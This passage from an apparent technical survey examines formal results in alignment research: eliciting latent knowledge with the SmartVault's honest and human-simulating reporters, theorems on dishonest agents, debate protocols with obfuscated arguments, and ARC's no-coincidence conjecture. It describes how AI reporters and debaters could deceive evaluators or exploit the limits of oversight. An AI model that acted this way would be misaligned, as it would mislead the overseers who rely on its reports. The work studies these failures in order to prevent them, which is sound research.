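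A common reply is that a negative result under generous assumptions also applies in less favourable conditions. Nayebi argues explicitly that if agreement is hard for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power and noiseless messages, it can only be harder for real people and machines. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer perfect knowledge of a person's policy, which no real observer has.

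The reply works when someone with the advantage that a generous assumption grants could imitate anyone without it. An observer who knows the whole policy can ignore part of it, so an observer who knows less cannot infer more. An agent with unlimited computing power can run any program that a weaker agent can, and an agent with a clear channel can add noise to its own messages. If the goal stays the same, dropping any of these assumptions cannot make it easier to reach.

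Rational agents cannot choose to ignore evidence, so they sometimes need more communication to agree than less rational agents do. For example, two agents that ignored all evidence and always gave 0.5 as their expectation would agree on everything without exchanging any bits, though their agreement would be worthless. Similarly, a hackable proxy may be harmless if a system optimizes it only a little, so a barrier that assumes unrestricted optimization may not apply to a weaker optimizer.

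The assumption that values exist as a mathematical object is harder to classify. A method meant to work for every possible person must work for someone whose values are a definite reward function, so a negative result about such people rules out a universal guarantee. But designers only need a method that works for actual people. If nobody has a definite reward function, there may be no single correct answer. The method's task might then be easier, because several answers would be acceptable, or harder, because it would also have to settle conflicts that people have not settled. The generous-assumptions argument cannot establish which, because dropping this assumption changes the goal.

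## Eliciting latent knowledge as a formal target

Eliciting latent knowledge looks easier to state exactly than value specification, because whether a diamond is in a room does not depend on what anyone wants. But stating the target exactly requires an exact account of what an AI system believes, which the report that introduced the problem did not have.

### The vault and its two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault that guards a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the building's many sensors and locks, so an AI system does. The core of the system is a predictor network that forecasts what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they would like.

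Some actions, such as replacing the diamond with a fake or making the camera show an old picture, lead to a good video for a bad reason. The people see only a diamond, but to forecast the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the camera no longer shows the room.

The natural remedy is a reporter, a second output of the same network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers can train it only on cases where they know the answer, for example clumsy attempts at tampering by a weak AI system, and then hope that it stays honest in cases nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues describe how this could fail. They suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. Two quite different reporters then fit the training data:

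- The direct translator finds the variables in the predictor's net that correspond to the human's idea of the diamond, and reports what they imply. This is the honest reporter.
- The human simulator takes the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from it, and reports that. It is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator happens to be human.

The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so training on such cases rewards them equally. Where people make mistakes, training rewards the simulator more because it copies the mistakes. In a sense, copying human judgement is even the correct way to reproduce the training labels, since people produced them.

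### Proposals and counterexamples

The 2021 report uses a game between a builder and a breaker to look for a solution. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which that strategy would produce a bad reporter, and the builder may argue that the description is inconsistent. If that argument fails, the builder has to propose another strategy. This is worst-case analysis, so the breaker's world need not be likely.

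One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label the video. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong in training. But another bad reporter could check all hundred weaknesses by doing the best possible reasoning within human concepts. It would fit the data but still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

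The builder can respond by using AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. The breaker answers that this may take too much computation. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only a little more computation than training the system without one, and gradient descent, the usual procedure for training networks, may find useful knowledge with far less computation than any assistant needs to explain it.

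Other proposals try to make training prefer the translator even though both reporters fit the data. A penalty on complexity may do this while the predictor is small, because the translator needs only a kind of dictionary, whereas the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If, for illustration, the simulator takes 10 million bits to describe, and the dictionary takes 1 million bits and grows in proportion to the predictor, the penalty favours the simulator once the predictor is more than ten times larger. A penalty on computation time has a similar but less decisive problem. The translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done, and Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of training cases would make this a lasting advantage.

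These counterexamples defeat proposals one at a time, although the breaker begins by trying to defeat a whole category, such as every way of penalizing complexity. Such a category is informally something like a technique class, but nobody defines it, and no theorem implies that the next idea will fail. Christiano and colleagues were fairly hopeful, reporting that Christiano would give perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

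The target is partly informal too. A solution must leave the system about as fast and as good at its original task as before, and the system must not give an answer that it "unambiguously" knows to be worse than another. The report lists signs of knowledge. For example, some feature of the system's computation should track the fact in question, and that feature should improve the system's predictions. The report offers no formal definition and does not anticipate one until someone solves the problem. The game can proceed without one, because the failures found so far are blatant. But a theorem about all members of a class needs a formal definition, because it cannot rely on people to recognize knowledge in each case.

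### An exact statement

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing definitions using causal influence diagrams, graphs in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows a direct influence. Chance nodes describe the world, a decision node D represents the system's answer, and a utility node U represents the reward in training. An arrow from a variable into D means that the system has access to that variable's value when it answers.

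A variable is observable for someone if they have direct access to it when they make their decision, and latent for them otherwise. ELK is concerned with variables that are latent for the developers, because the developers' reward cannot depend on these directly. The system may have access to such a variable, or it may just be better at inferring it. In one of the paper's examples, a drone streams its laser measurements to its human operator. The operator receives all the data but cannot interpret the points, while the drone can infer the shape of the object ahead.

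The other definitions build on this:

- A distributional shift is a change in how some variables come about. A wind gauge that jams and always reads zero is one.
- An agent is a map that gives a policy for every distributional shift. It is robustly capable if each of these policies is optimal, and robustly capable on a set of distributions if this holds for every member of the set.
- A training strategy consists of a reward that depends only on what the developers observe, a procedure for collecting data from the distributions available to them, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent.
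- An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the agent observes.

A football referee can be honest without being truthful, either because he follows a linesman's mistaken flag or because he overrules a correct one, wrongly believing that his linesmen have taken bribes. Solving ELK means specifying a training strategy that produces a robustly capable and honest agent that can answer questions about every variable, including those latent for the developers.

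If honesty only requires reporting a best guess, a reporter that is 51% sure the diamond is there can honestly say "It's there" without disclosing its doubt, which a guard would want to know about. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition because language models mostly make plain assertions. Economists and statisticians can elicit full probabilities with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster maximizes her expected payment by stating what she really believes. But these rules assume that the forecaster wants the payment. A deployed AI system may receive nothing for its answers, so training has to give it aims that keep it honest without payment.

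By Theorem 4.1, if the agent's observations are enough to determine a variable, then in almost all environments of a certain kind there is a level of capability above which the agent's best guess is always correct. Above that level, honest and truthful policies coincide. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent must have learned a nearly correct causal model if it does nearly as well as possible under every shift. Once the error in that model is small enough, the true value has a probability above one half and becomes the agent's best guess.

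Under the theorem, developers who could check every answer could reward the agent for true answers without needing to read its beliefs, which they can't observe. But the theorem's conditions are demanding. "Enough to determine" means with probability 1, so checks that are right 99% of the time do not qualify. The agent's answer must also affect nothing except its reward, a condition that is hard to meet in the vault example, where the owners use the answers to decide what to do next.

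### A spliced cable

A constructed example shows what can go wrong when developers cannot check everything. The vault's camera sends its picture through a cable. The system sees the picture and can measure whether anyone has spliced the cable, while the evaluator sees only the picture. During training nobody touches the cable, the picture is always accurate, and the diamond is there 90% of the time, but the system has learned elsewhere what a splice means. After training, in 20% of cases, thieves splice the cable, take the diamond and feed in a picture of it.

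| What the system observes | Share of cases in training | Share of cases later | Honest answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in picture, cable intact | 90% | 72% | There | There |
| Empty pedestal in picture, cable intact | 10% | 8% | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond in picture, cable spliced | 0% | 20% | Gone | There |

A picture of the diamond is accurate in 72 out of every 92 cases, or 78%, so even a careful evaluator who knows how often thieves strike should guess that the diamond is there.

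Suppose an answer earns 1 if it agrees with the evaluator and 0 otherwise. The honest policy and the simulator both earn 1 in every training case. After training, the evaluator is right only 80% of the time. The honest policy is still always right, so it agrees with her in just those cases, while the simulator always agrees with her, even when she is wrong.

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if the system's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Suppose thieves splice the cable in 1% of training cases and the evaluator believes the picture. The simulator still earns 1 on average, but the honest policy now earns 0.99. Any agent that is optimal for the training reward must therefore say "there" when the cable is spliced, which is dishonest. A real training run, however, may stop short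 of the optimum and never pick up a difference of 0.01. If the evaluator instead presses the wrong button at random in 1% of cases, both policies earn 0.99, so the honest policy is at no disadvantage.

The paper's main result concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. It relies on the idea of goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two rewards if, on every training distribution, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. In the vault example, "agree with the evaluator" and "say what is most likely true" are two such rewards.

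Lemma 1 holds for any ambiguous environment, whether or not the task is answering questions. Suppose that the two rewards diverge somewhere outside training, so that every policy which is optimal for the wrong one there is very bad by the right one. Suppose also that the training strategy may produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. Then it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong reward outside training. To prove this, take an agent that is optimal for the wrong reward everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, it is also optimal for the right reward in training, so it is one of the agents that the strategy may produce. ("Very bad" has no numerical threshold in the paper, which leaves one loose word in an otherwise exact statement.)

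Theorem 5.2 applies this to ELK. Suppose the reward follows the evaluator's best guess, and she never errs on the training distributions but does err on some distribution outside them. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

### Behaviour and indifference

The abstract states the conclusion differently, as the claim that no feedback-based training strategy "that depends only on agent behaviour" produces an honest agent with certainty. Depending only on behaviour is not the same as being indifferent, and which methods the theorem covers depends on which condition is used.

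A learner trained only on graded answers can still prefer some of the policies that fit them over others. Suppose it always chooses the simplest. In the vault, the simplest policy that fits the training cases is probably to read the picture and ignore the cable, so this learner would reliably become a simulator. Now suppose the system already has an internal variable for the diamond's location, and working out the evaluator's opinion takes several further steps. The simplest policy is then to report that variable, so the same learner would be honest. Theorem 5.2 applies in neither case, because a learner that prefers simple policies is not indifferent.

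Even a strategy that isn't limited to behaviour may produce either an honest agent or a simulator. This can happen if developers inspect a network's weights but find nothing there that separates the two.

Counting a preference for simplicity as information beyond behaviour would only partly defend the abstract. Christiano and colleagues do roughly this when they say that going beyond behaviour "seems necessary" and then discuss penalties on a reporter's parameters and computation. The defence covers penalties that developers add deliberately, but not the preferences that come with a network's design and with gradient descent, which operate even when the reward depends only on answers. Aaronson's explanation of why a learner settles on "green" rather than "grue" relies on a preference of this second kind.

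The technique class therefore has a coverage problem, because its widest version includes no learner that generalizes at all. With ten kinds of observation that never occur in training and two possible answers to each, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies do equally well in training. If a strategy is indifferent between all of them, there is no reason to expect correct answers outside training, let alone honest ones. It might produce an agent that answers correctly until the year is 2022 and then says "banana". Christiano and colleagues give this example but set it aside because they think any realistic training method would exclude it.

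The class can be narrowed. The proof works for any strategy that may produce the simulator, even one that is not indifferent between all capable agents, and many real methods may well fit this description. But the theorem is then close to the claim that developers who cannot exclude the simulator cannot be certain of getting an honest agent.

### Whether the theorem follows from its definitions

The proof does little to answer the charge that the result is nearly definitional. In the theorem, agents are rewarded in training for agreeing with the evaluator. A simulator always agrees with the evaluator, so it is optimal in training by construction. A strategy that may produce any agent that is optimal in training may therefore produce the simulator. This argument is complete without Lemma 1. The other conditions only make the conclusion interesting. Because the evaluator is perfect in training,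 the honest agent is optimal there too, and the evaluator's errors elsewhere make the simulator dishonest in those cases.

Baker and colleagues had to construct the failing cases for the relativization barrier, but the failing case for eliciting latent knowledge was known in advance. The 2021 report had described the simulator and noted that the two reporters have "identical loss" on the training data.

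Another weakness is that the definition of indifference depends on what the developers know as well as on the method. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may output either. If someone proved that an algorithm always prefers honest reporters, the algorithm would leave the class of indifferent strategies without having changed. By contrast, whether a proof relativizes does not depend on who is reading it. One easy repair is to let the algorithm return a set of agents and call it indifferent between any two in the set, but someone would still have to show that real training methods return sets that contain simulators.

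The negative result also depends entirely on indifference. The paper defines a training algorithm as any map from an initial agent and a dataset to a trained agent. One such map ignores both inputs and returns an honest agent. Nobody knows how to write that map down for a real system, but it exists mathematically, so no theorem could rule out every training strategy under this definition. Despite its title, the paper therefore proves a barrier theorem rather than an impossibility theorem.

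The best reply to the charge is that an easily proved result can still be useful. Developers can use this one to ask of any proposal what would make training favour an honest agent over a simulator. A perfect score on questions that people can check is not enough, because the simulator would also get one. An answer could be a set of training cases on which the simulator would score worse than the honest agent, a bias in the learner that demonstrably favours honesty, or evidence from inside the network. Each of these is a way around the result, but the 2021 counterexamples show how the obvious versions of the first two can fail.

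This reply seems right, but it suggests that Theorem 5.2 is a modest contribution. Researchers who had read the 2021 report already knew they had to break the tie. The more useful contributions are the definition of honesty, which turns a judgement about what a system "really knows" into a comparison of probabilities, and the clear separation of Theorem 5.1 from Theorem 5.2. For developers who worry about simulators, the first concern should be predictable errors in their labels, since these break the tie in the simulator's favour. Christiano and colleagues set such errors aside, partly because they saw several plausible ways to eliminate them.

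The phrase "may output" also doesn't specify a probability. A strategy that produces a simulator once in a billion runs fails to guarantee honesty, just like one that always produces a simulator. This is appropriate for a worst-case standard like that of the 2021 report. But someone deciding whether to trust a particular reporter needs to know how often training goes wrong, which they could learn only from experiments or a theory of how networks generalize.

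### Variables that people and machines do not share

Friedl and colleagues list several limits of their work. They consider only questions about the value of a variable, not, for example, questions about what causes what, and they assume that each question refers unambiguously to one variable. They also assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and lacks only some information, an assumption they call overly optimistic. They offer no solutions.

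The most important assumption is that the agent's model contains the same variables as the true model of the environment, and that developers and agent agree on what those variables are. This excludes ontology mismatch, the possibility that a system uses different concepts to describe the world than the people who question it. Christiano and colleagues devoted most of their report to this problem and credited earlier researchers with recognizing its importance, though they could not say whether it accounts for 50% or 5% of ELK's remaining difficulty.

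Some mismatches are mild. A person might think of the diamond's location as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag", while the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space. A short program that loops over the points can translate between the two. Other mismatches would be harder to translate. A system might forecast society from principles that never refer to an individual's beliefs, or it might reason in ways that people would not recognize as abstractions at all. The last kind worries Christiano and colleagues most. It also defeats one of their more ambitious proposals, in which people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, because the best model may have no concept of diamonds or robbers.

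The formal definition of honesty does not determine which answer is honest in such cases. It depends on which value of a variable is most probable under the agent's model, and a variable missing from the model has no probabilities to compare. Friedl and colleagues themselves ask what an honest answer would be about a variable that maps to nothing in the agent's model.

Honesty can be defined relative to a translation, a function that calculates the human variable from the agent's variables, but the requirement is empty if the translation can be chosen freely. In the vault, suppose that the agent's model has one variable for the atoms on the pedestal and another for the picture. After a splice, the honest answer is "gone" if the translation uses the atoms variable but "there" if it uses the picture variable, in which case the simulator counts as honest. The two translations agree on every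 training case. Armstrong and Mindermann could similarly fit any reward to any behaviour because they could choose the planner freely.

Somebody therefore has to specify which translation is correct. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise way to do so, nor even a general reason to expect the right function to exist. They offer judgements about cases instead. In one, people explain influenza by miasma, or bad air, while their AI system knows about viruses. If ten guests at a party catch the flu, the system should say that miasma was present, because the word refers, however badly, to whatever usually makes people fall ill together. If someone poisoned the guests, the system should say that there was no miasma, even though the pattern of illness looks the same. The principle seems to be that a human word should refer to the real cause behind the patterns people use it to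 explain. This is reasonable, but nobody has turned it into a definition.

The report avoids the worst of this by asking only for "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to people and have an unambiguous answer. This includes whether the diamond has left the room, but not whether an object that an AI system assembled from atoms is really a strawberry. The restriction removes borderline cases, but the system may still represent an unambiguous fact in a way very unlike how people do.

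The assumption of shared variables does not weaken the negative theorem, because a barrier for systems that represent the world in human terms also rules out a method meant for every system. But it makes the formal target much less faithful to the original problem. A training strategy could fully meet the formal definition of a solution and still fail on the systems the 2021 report was meant to address.

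### What behaviour reveals about beliefs

Friedl's theorem leaves the agent's goal uncertain, but a related theorem shows that problems remain even when observers know the goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that maximizes a known utility according to a world model that observers cannot see. They assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the outcome of each of its decisions in the training environment. They then ask what observers can infer from its behaviour there about its choices after the environment shifts.

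In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI system chooses between treatments A and B. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is at the better of two levels in 40% of patients. After training, every patient also receives a drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. Bellot and colleagues write down two causal models that agree exactly on everything observable in training. In the first model, treatment A would succeed in 20% of patients on the drug and treatment B in 80%. In the second, treatment A would succeed in 80% and treatment B in 40%. Two agents, one with each model, would behave identically in training but choose different treatments once patients receive the drug.

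They also prove exactly when observers can rule a decision out. The simplest version applies if the agent decides without further observations and its decision does not affect the variable that the shift fixes. Let p be the share of training cases in which that variable already has its new value, and let a and b be the success rates of options A and B in those cases. Nothing in the data limits what would happen in the remaining cases. At worst A would always fail there and B would always succeed, so observers can rule out B only if

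ap > bp + (1 − p), which is the same as a − b > (1 − p)/p.

In the medical example, a is 1, b is 0.5 and p is 0.4. Observers could be sure that the agent would not choose the first treatment only if the gap between the success rates exceeded 1.5, which is impossible. If p were 0.9, a gap of about 0.11 would be enough. If p is one half or less, observers can never rule anything out.

This result is more informative than Theorem 5.2 as a limit on methods. It states a condition in quantities that observers can estimate, and the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, since whenever it fails, two models fit the data but disagree about the best decision. The result is discouraging for ELK because undetectable tampering is by nature rare in training data, and the condition cannot hold for rare events. But it shares a limitation with Theorem 5.2. It treats all world models that fit the data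 equally, however contrived, while a real learner may strongly prefer one of them.

### Attempts since the theorem

Published responses to the June 2026 theorem are hard to find. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an index of forum posts on the problem, shows that discussion peaked in 2022, when the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for proposals. By 2025, some contributors were writing about obstacles in the Center's agenda.

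*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) starts from the same distinction between a translator and a simulator, and its method can at least serve as a test of how the theorem applies to new proposals. The method trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, telling the model how good the oversight is. In use, it then asks for the answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. In the vault, developers might train on verdicts from an evaluator with one camera, then from evaluators with two cameras or with a gauge on the cable, and finally ask for the verdict of someone who sees everything.

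Verdicts from evaluators at several levels of oversight show how judgements change as oversight improves, which a single evaluator's verdicts cannot. A system that has learned only to imitate the one-camera evaluator would now lose reward. However, training may still not distinguish "what a perfectly informed evaluator would say" from "what the best evaluator in training would say", because the two can agree on every training case and differ when thieves use a trick that no evaluator in training could detect. The method therefore relies on the model to continue the trend past the best oversight in training. A learner with the right bias would do that, but Theorem 5.2 gives no evidence on whether language models have that bias.

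## Debate and model inspection as formally defined classes of methods

It is unclear how widely the theorem about eliciting latent knowledge applies, because the class of techniques it covers depends on what developers know about their training method. Research on debate and model inspection avoids this problem by taking its classes from complexity theory. In debate, AI systems argue in front of a much weaker judge, and the class consists of possible rules for the argument. In inspection, an algorithm examines the inside of a system, and the class consists of checks that finish in polynomial time.

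### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier to try to convince it that a statement is true. The verifier is limited to polynomial time but can use random numbers. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true statement with high probability, and the verifier must reject a false statement with high probability, whatever the prover does. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and colleagues, proved that IP equals PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

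The proof relies on arithmetization, which the algebrization barrier later addressed. Take the formula "x or y", which is true for three of the four possible inputs. The polynomial x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its four values should add up to 3. The prover can convince the verifier of this total as follows, with all arithmetic modulo the prime 101:

1. The prover adds up the polynomial over both values of y and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3.
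2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5, where x + 1 equals 6. The prover substitutes 5 for x in the original polynomial and sends the result, 5 − 4y. The verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 6.
3. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7, and evaluates both 5 − 4y and the original polynomial at that point. Both equal −23, so the verifier accepts.

A prover who claims a total of 4 has to send a false polynomial in the first step, such as 2x + 1. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one point, so the verifier's random number almost always forces the prover to defend another false claim. The prover gets through both rounds undetected with probability at most 2/101. Adding four values directly would be easier, but the same method works with 100 variables and 2¹⁰⁰ values, given a larger prime.

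### Debate with human judgement as an oracle

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge, who rewards the winner. They modelled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and the debaters as players with unlimited computing power. In this model, debate can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE.

A computation of about a million steps illustrates the argument. The first debater claims that the computation ends in "yes" and states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. The second debater chooses a half to dispute, and the first debater states the memory contents in the middle of that half. After 20 rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it. If the original claim is true, the first debater can describe every midpoint correctly, so no half contains an error. If the claim is false,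 at least one half is wrong in each round, and the second debater can keep choosing a wrong half until the judge checks a wrong step. Each extra round doubles the length of computation a debate can cover, so polynomially many rounds are enough for an exponentially long one. Debate cannot go beyond PSPACE because a machine with polynomial memory can search all possible debates and work out who wins.

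In theory, then, a single prover and a pair of debaters can settle the same questions, but Irving pointed out that they are no longer equivalent when the judge is a person. Nobody has a formula for human judgement, so it has to be modelled as an oracle, the H discussed earlier. Irving concluded that such a scheme is interesting for alignment only if it relativizes, meaning that it still works when everyone has access to the same oracle.

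The debate argument relativizes because, if a step of the disputed computation is a question to H, the judge can ask H that question when the debate reaches it. Shamir's argument does not relativize, because the verifier has to evaluate the polynomial at points such as x = 5 and y = 7, as in the third step of the example. H can answer questions about cases in which a feature is present or absent, but no person can judge a case in which the feature is present to degree 5. The verifier could calculate the missing value from H's answers to all the ordinary cases, but with 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ such cases.

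No protocol with a single prover can remove this limit. Suppose a plan has 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes and an AI system claims that H would approve of them all. Suppose also that, whenever this claim is true, some protocol lets an honest system convince the judge of it with probability at least 2/3. If H instead disapproves of one randomly chosen outcome, a dishonest system can still say exactly what the honest one would have said if H approved of them all. The judge can notice the difference only by asking H about that outcome. If she can ask a million questions, her chance of doing so is below 10⁻²⁴, so she accepts the false claim almost as often as she would have accepted the true one.

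This is a small barrier theorem with an exact target statement and an exact class of techniques. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser published a result of this kind in 1988. Adding an opponent avoids the barrier, because a second AI system can name the bad outcome and the judge then needs to ask H only one question. A single prover might still do well with actual human judgement, which is far more regular than an oracle with one random exception.

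In 1975, Baker and his colleagues treated relativization as a limitation of proofs, because a proof that ignores the inside of a computation cannot settle P versus NP. People designing ways to supervise AI systems instead need their methods to relativize, because they have to work without knowing how human judgement works internally.

### How much of Aaronson's objection remains

Aaronson objects that theorems such as IP = PSPACE need a formal statement to verify, and that nobody can formalize the claim that an AI system will be nice. The oracle H partly answers this objection, because the statement can be "this procedure, which asks H whether each listed outcome is acceptable, finds no unacceptable one". This statement is exact even though nobody has defined "acceptable".

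Somebody still has to write the procedure, specifying which outcomes to consider, how to predict them and how to describe them to a person. A serious omission in any of these would make a correct verdict useless. A debate about a plan verifies an answer about that plan, but it does not directly establish that the debaters will behave well in other situations, which is closer to what Aaronson meant by "nice". The oracle therefore removes the need to define human values, but much of the work of relating those values to real outcomes remains.

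The theorem is also stated in terms of H's actual answers, including the mistakes. Suppose H wrongly disapproves of 1% of acceptable outcomes. A procedure that asks H about a million outcomes and rejects a plan if H disapproves of any of them will reject almost every good plan, and a debater who wants the plan to fail only has to find one of about 10,000 errors. Irving raised a related problem with modeling the judge as always reaching the same verdict on the same debate. A real judge is less predictable, so a losing debater may gain by telling a risky lie. Irving suggested that debates with more than two players might reduce this incentive, but that cannot be tested in a model where the same debate always gets the same verdict.

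Complexity classes can also make a scheme look stronger than it is. Irving expects schemes that reach larger classes to help people notice more problems, all else being equal. Debate with a fixed number of turns reaches only a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP and lies within PSPACE. Adding cross-examination of the debaters raises this to NEXP, the class of problems with exponentially long solutions that can be checked in exponential time. In another scheme, called market making, one system predicts what a person will eventually conclude and another looks for arguments that change the prediction. Formally, market making reaches every problem a computer can solve. Irving doubts that this is the right theorem, because the formal version ignores how little human data would be available for training. An exact technique class can still have poor coverage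 if its definition leaves out a constraint that every real method faces.

### Obfuscated arguments

The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and experiments with people showed why this assumption matters. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described debates in which a dishonest debater presented a long argument with a flaw that neither side could locate. The honest debater could tell that the conclusion was wrong, but could not tell the judge which step to reject. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

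Factoring is a simple example. Let N be a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes of similar size. Fast tests can show that N is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime because it has no divisor in the lower half of the range from 2 to √N, and none in the upper half. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false, but not which. If he guesses correctly, the dishonest debater splits that half in two, and the honest debater has to guess again. He must guess correctly about 1,000 times in a row to narrow the range down to the divisor. The dishonest debater can do all this without knowing where the divisor is.

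In this case the honest debater could win by presenting the primality test instead. In many real disputes he would have no such alternative, because experts often recognize a wrong conclusion without being able to break their reasons into steps that a layperson can check. The PSPACE theorem remains true, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor N, and nobody can build such debaters.

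Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed part of the problem in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. In their protocols, an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one that can use exponential time. The protocols work if the honest debater can carry out the whole disputed procedure itself, even though the human judge cannot. They do not help when the honest debater knows the answer but not which steps of the opposing argument are sound.

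In June 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, presented a newer protocol by the same researchers in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*. The debaters have different roles:

1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each smaller claim.
3. The prover chooses a smaller claim and argues that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
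4. The debate continues in the same way on that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the flaw. Suppose an argument depends on 100 steps all being true, and one is false, but neither side can find it. The estimator can give each step a probability of 99%. If the steps were independent, the probability that all of them are true would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so these estimates do not support the conclusion. To defeat them, the prover would have to identify steps for which 99% is wrong in a particular direction, which it cannot do reliably without knowing where the flaw is.

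However, a dishonest estimator could use the same estimates against an honest prover whose 100 steps are all true. The difference between 99% and 100% on any one step is small and hard to demonstrate, but together these differences undermine the conclusion. The protocol's main assumption, stability, excludes such cases. It requires that a true claim have an argument whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. For example, a claim that at least half of 100 sensors detected a leak is stable if about 90 of them did, because lowering each sensor's probability by one percentage point lowers the expected number of detections by only one.

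Under this assumption, an honest debater can win with computing power comparable to its opponent's. This is a stronger guarantee than earlier protocols give debaters of limited power, but it is unknown how many important questions have stable arguments, so it is hard to estimate how widely this class of techniques applies. Mathematical proofs are generally not stable, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof, while claims that rest on many independent observations often have stable arguments. Like other results on debate, the theorem also applies only to debaters who play well, and training has to produce them.

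### The no-coincidence conjecture

Model inspection examines a system's computation rather than the statements it makes in a debate. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) offers the most exact proposal for doing this. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, instead of the expected 10%, most mathematicians would assume there was an explanation, even if nobody had a proof.

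The Center's version is about reversible circuits, whose gates never map two different inputs to the same output. Let C be such a circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives the circuit C and a string π that serves as an explanation, such that:

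- For every circuit C with property P, there is a string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that V accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no string at all.

With n = 10, the circuit has 30 input bits, and 2²⁰ inputs, or about a million, end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each of these has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of violations of P is therefore 1,024, and the chance of none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

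For larger n, this estimate becomes too low, which supports the Center's argument. A circuit that flips every bit has property P, because final zeros always become final ones. The Center suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, each gate chosen from the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. With n = 20, the chance that the first layer's gates all flip their bits and the other gates all do nothing is about e⁻⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰, far greater than the e⁻¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ that the random estimate gives for property P. When a circuit has the property, structure is therefore a much more likely cause than chance.

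The verifier V is allowed to make some mistakes, and some are unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and has no visible structure in the other 2n. Then only 2ⁿ inputs matter, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P, so the circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept some explanation for each such circuit that has the property, but the natural explanation, that the first n bits do not matter, fits just as well when the property fails. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Center, has also explained how to distinguish an outrageous coincidence from an ordinary one without relying on mathematicians' taste. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and these do not need a reason.

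The Center rejected simpler statements before settling on this one. It first considered explanations for why some ordinary single-bit circuits always output 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit compute a constant function, and a verifier could succeed by trying a few random inputs without reading any explanation. Another early version, about counting triangles in random graphs, turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason. The Center says it would revise the current version too if someone found a similar trick.

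### What a refutation would rule out

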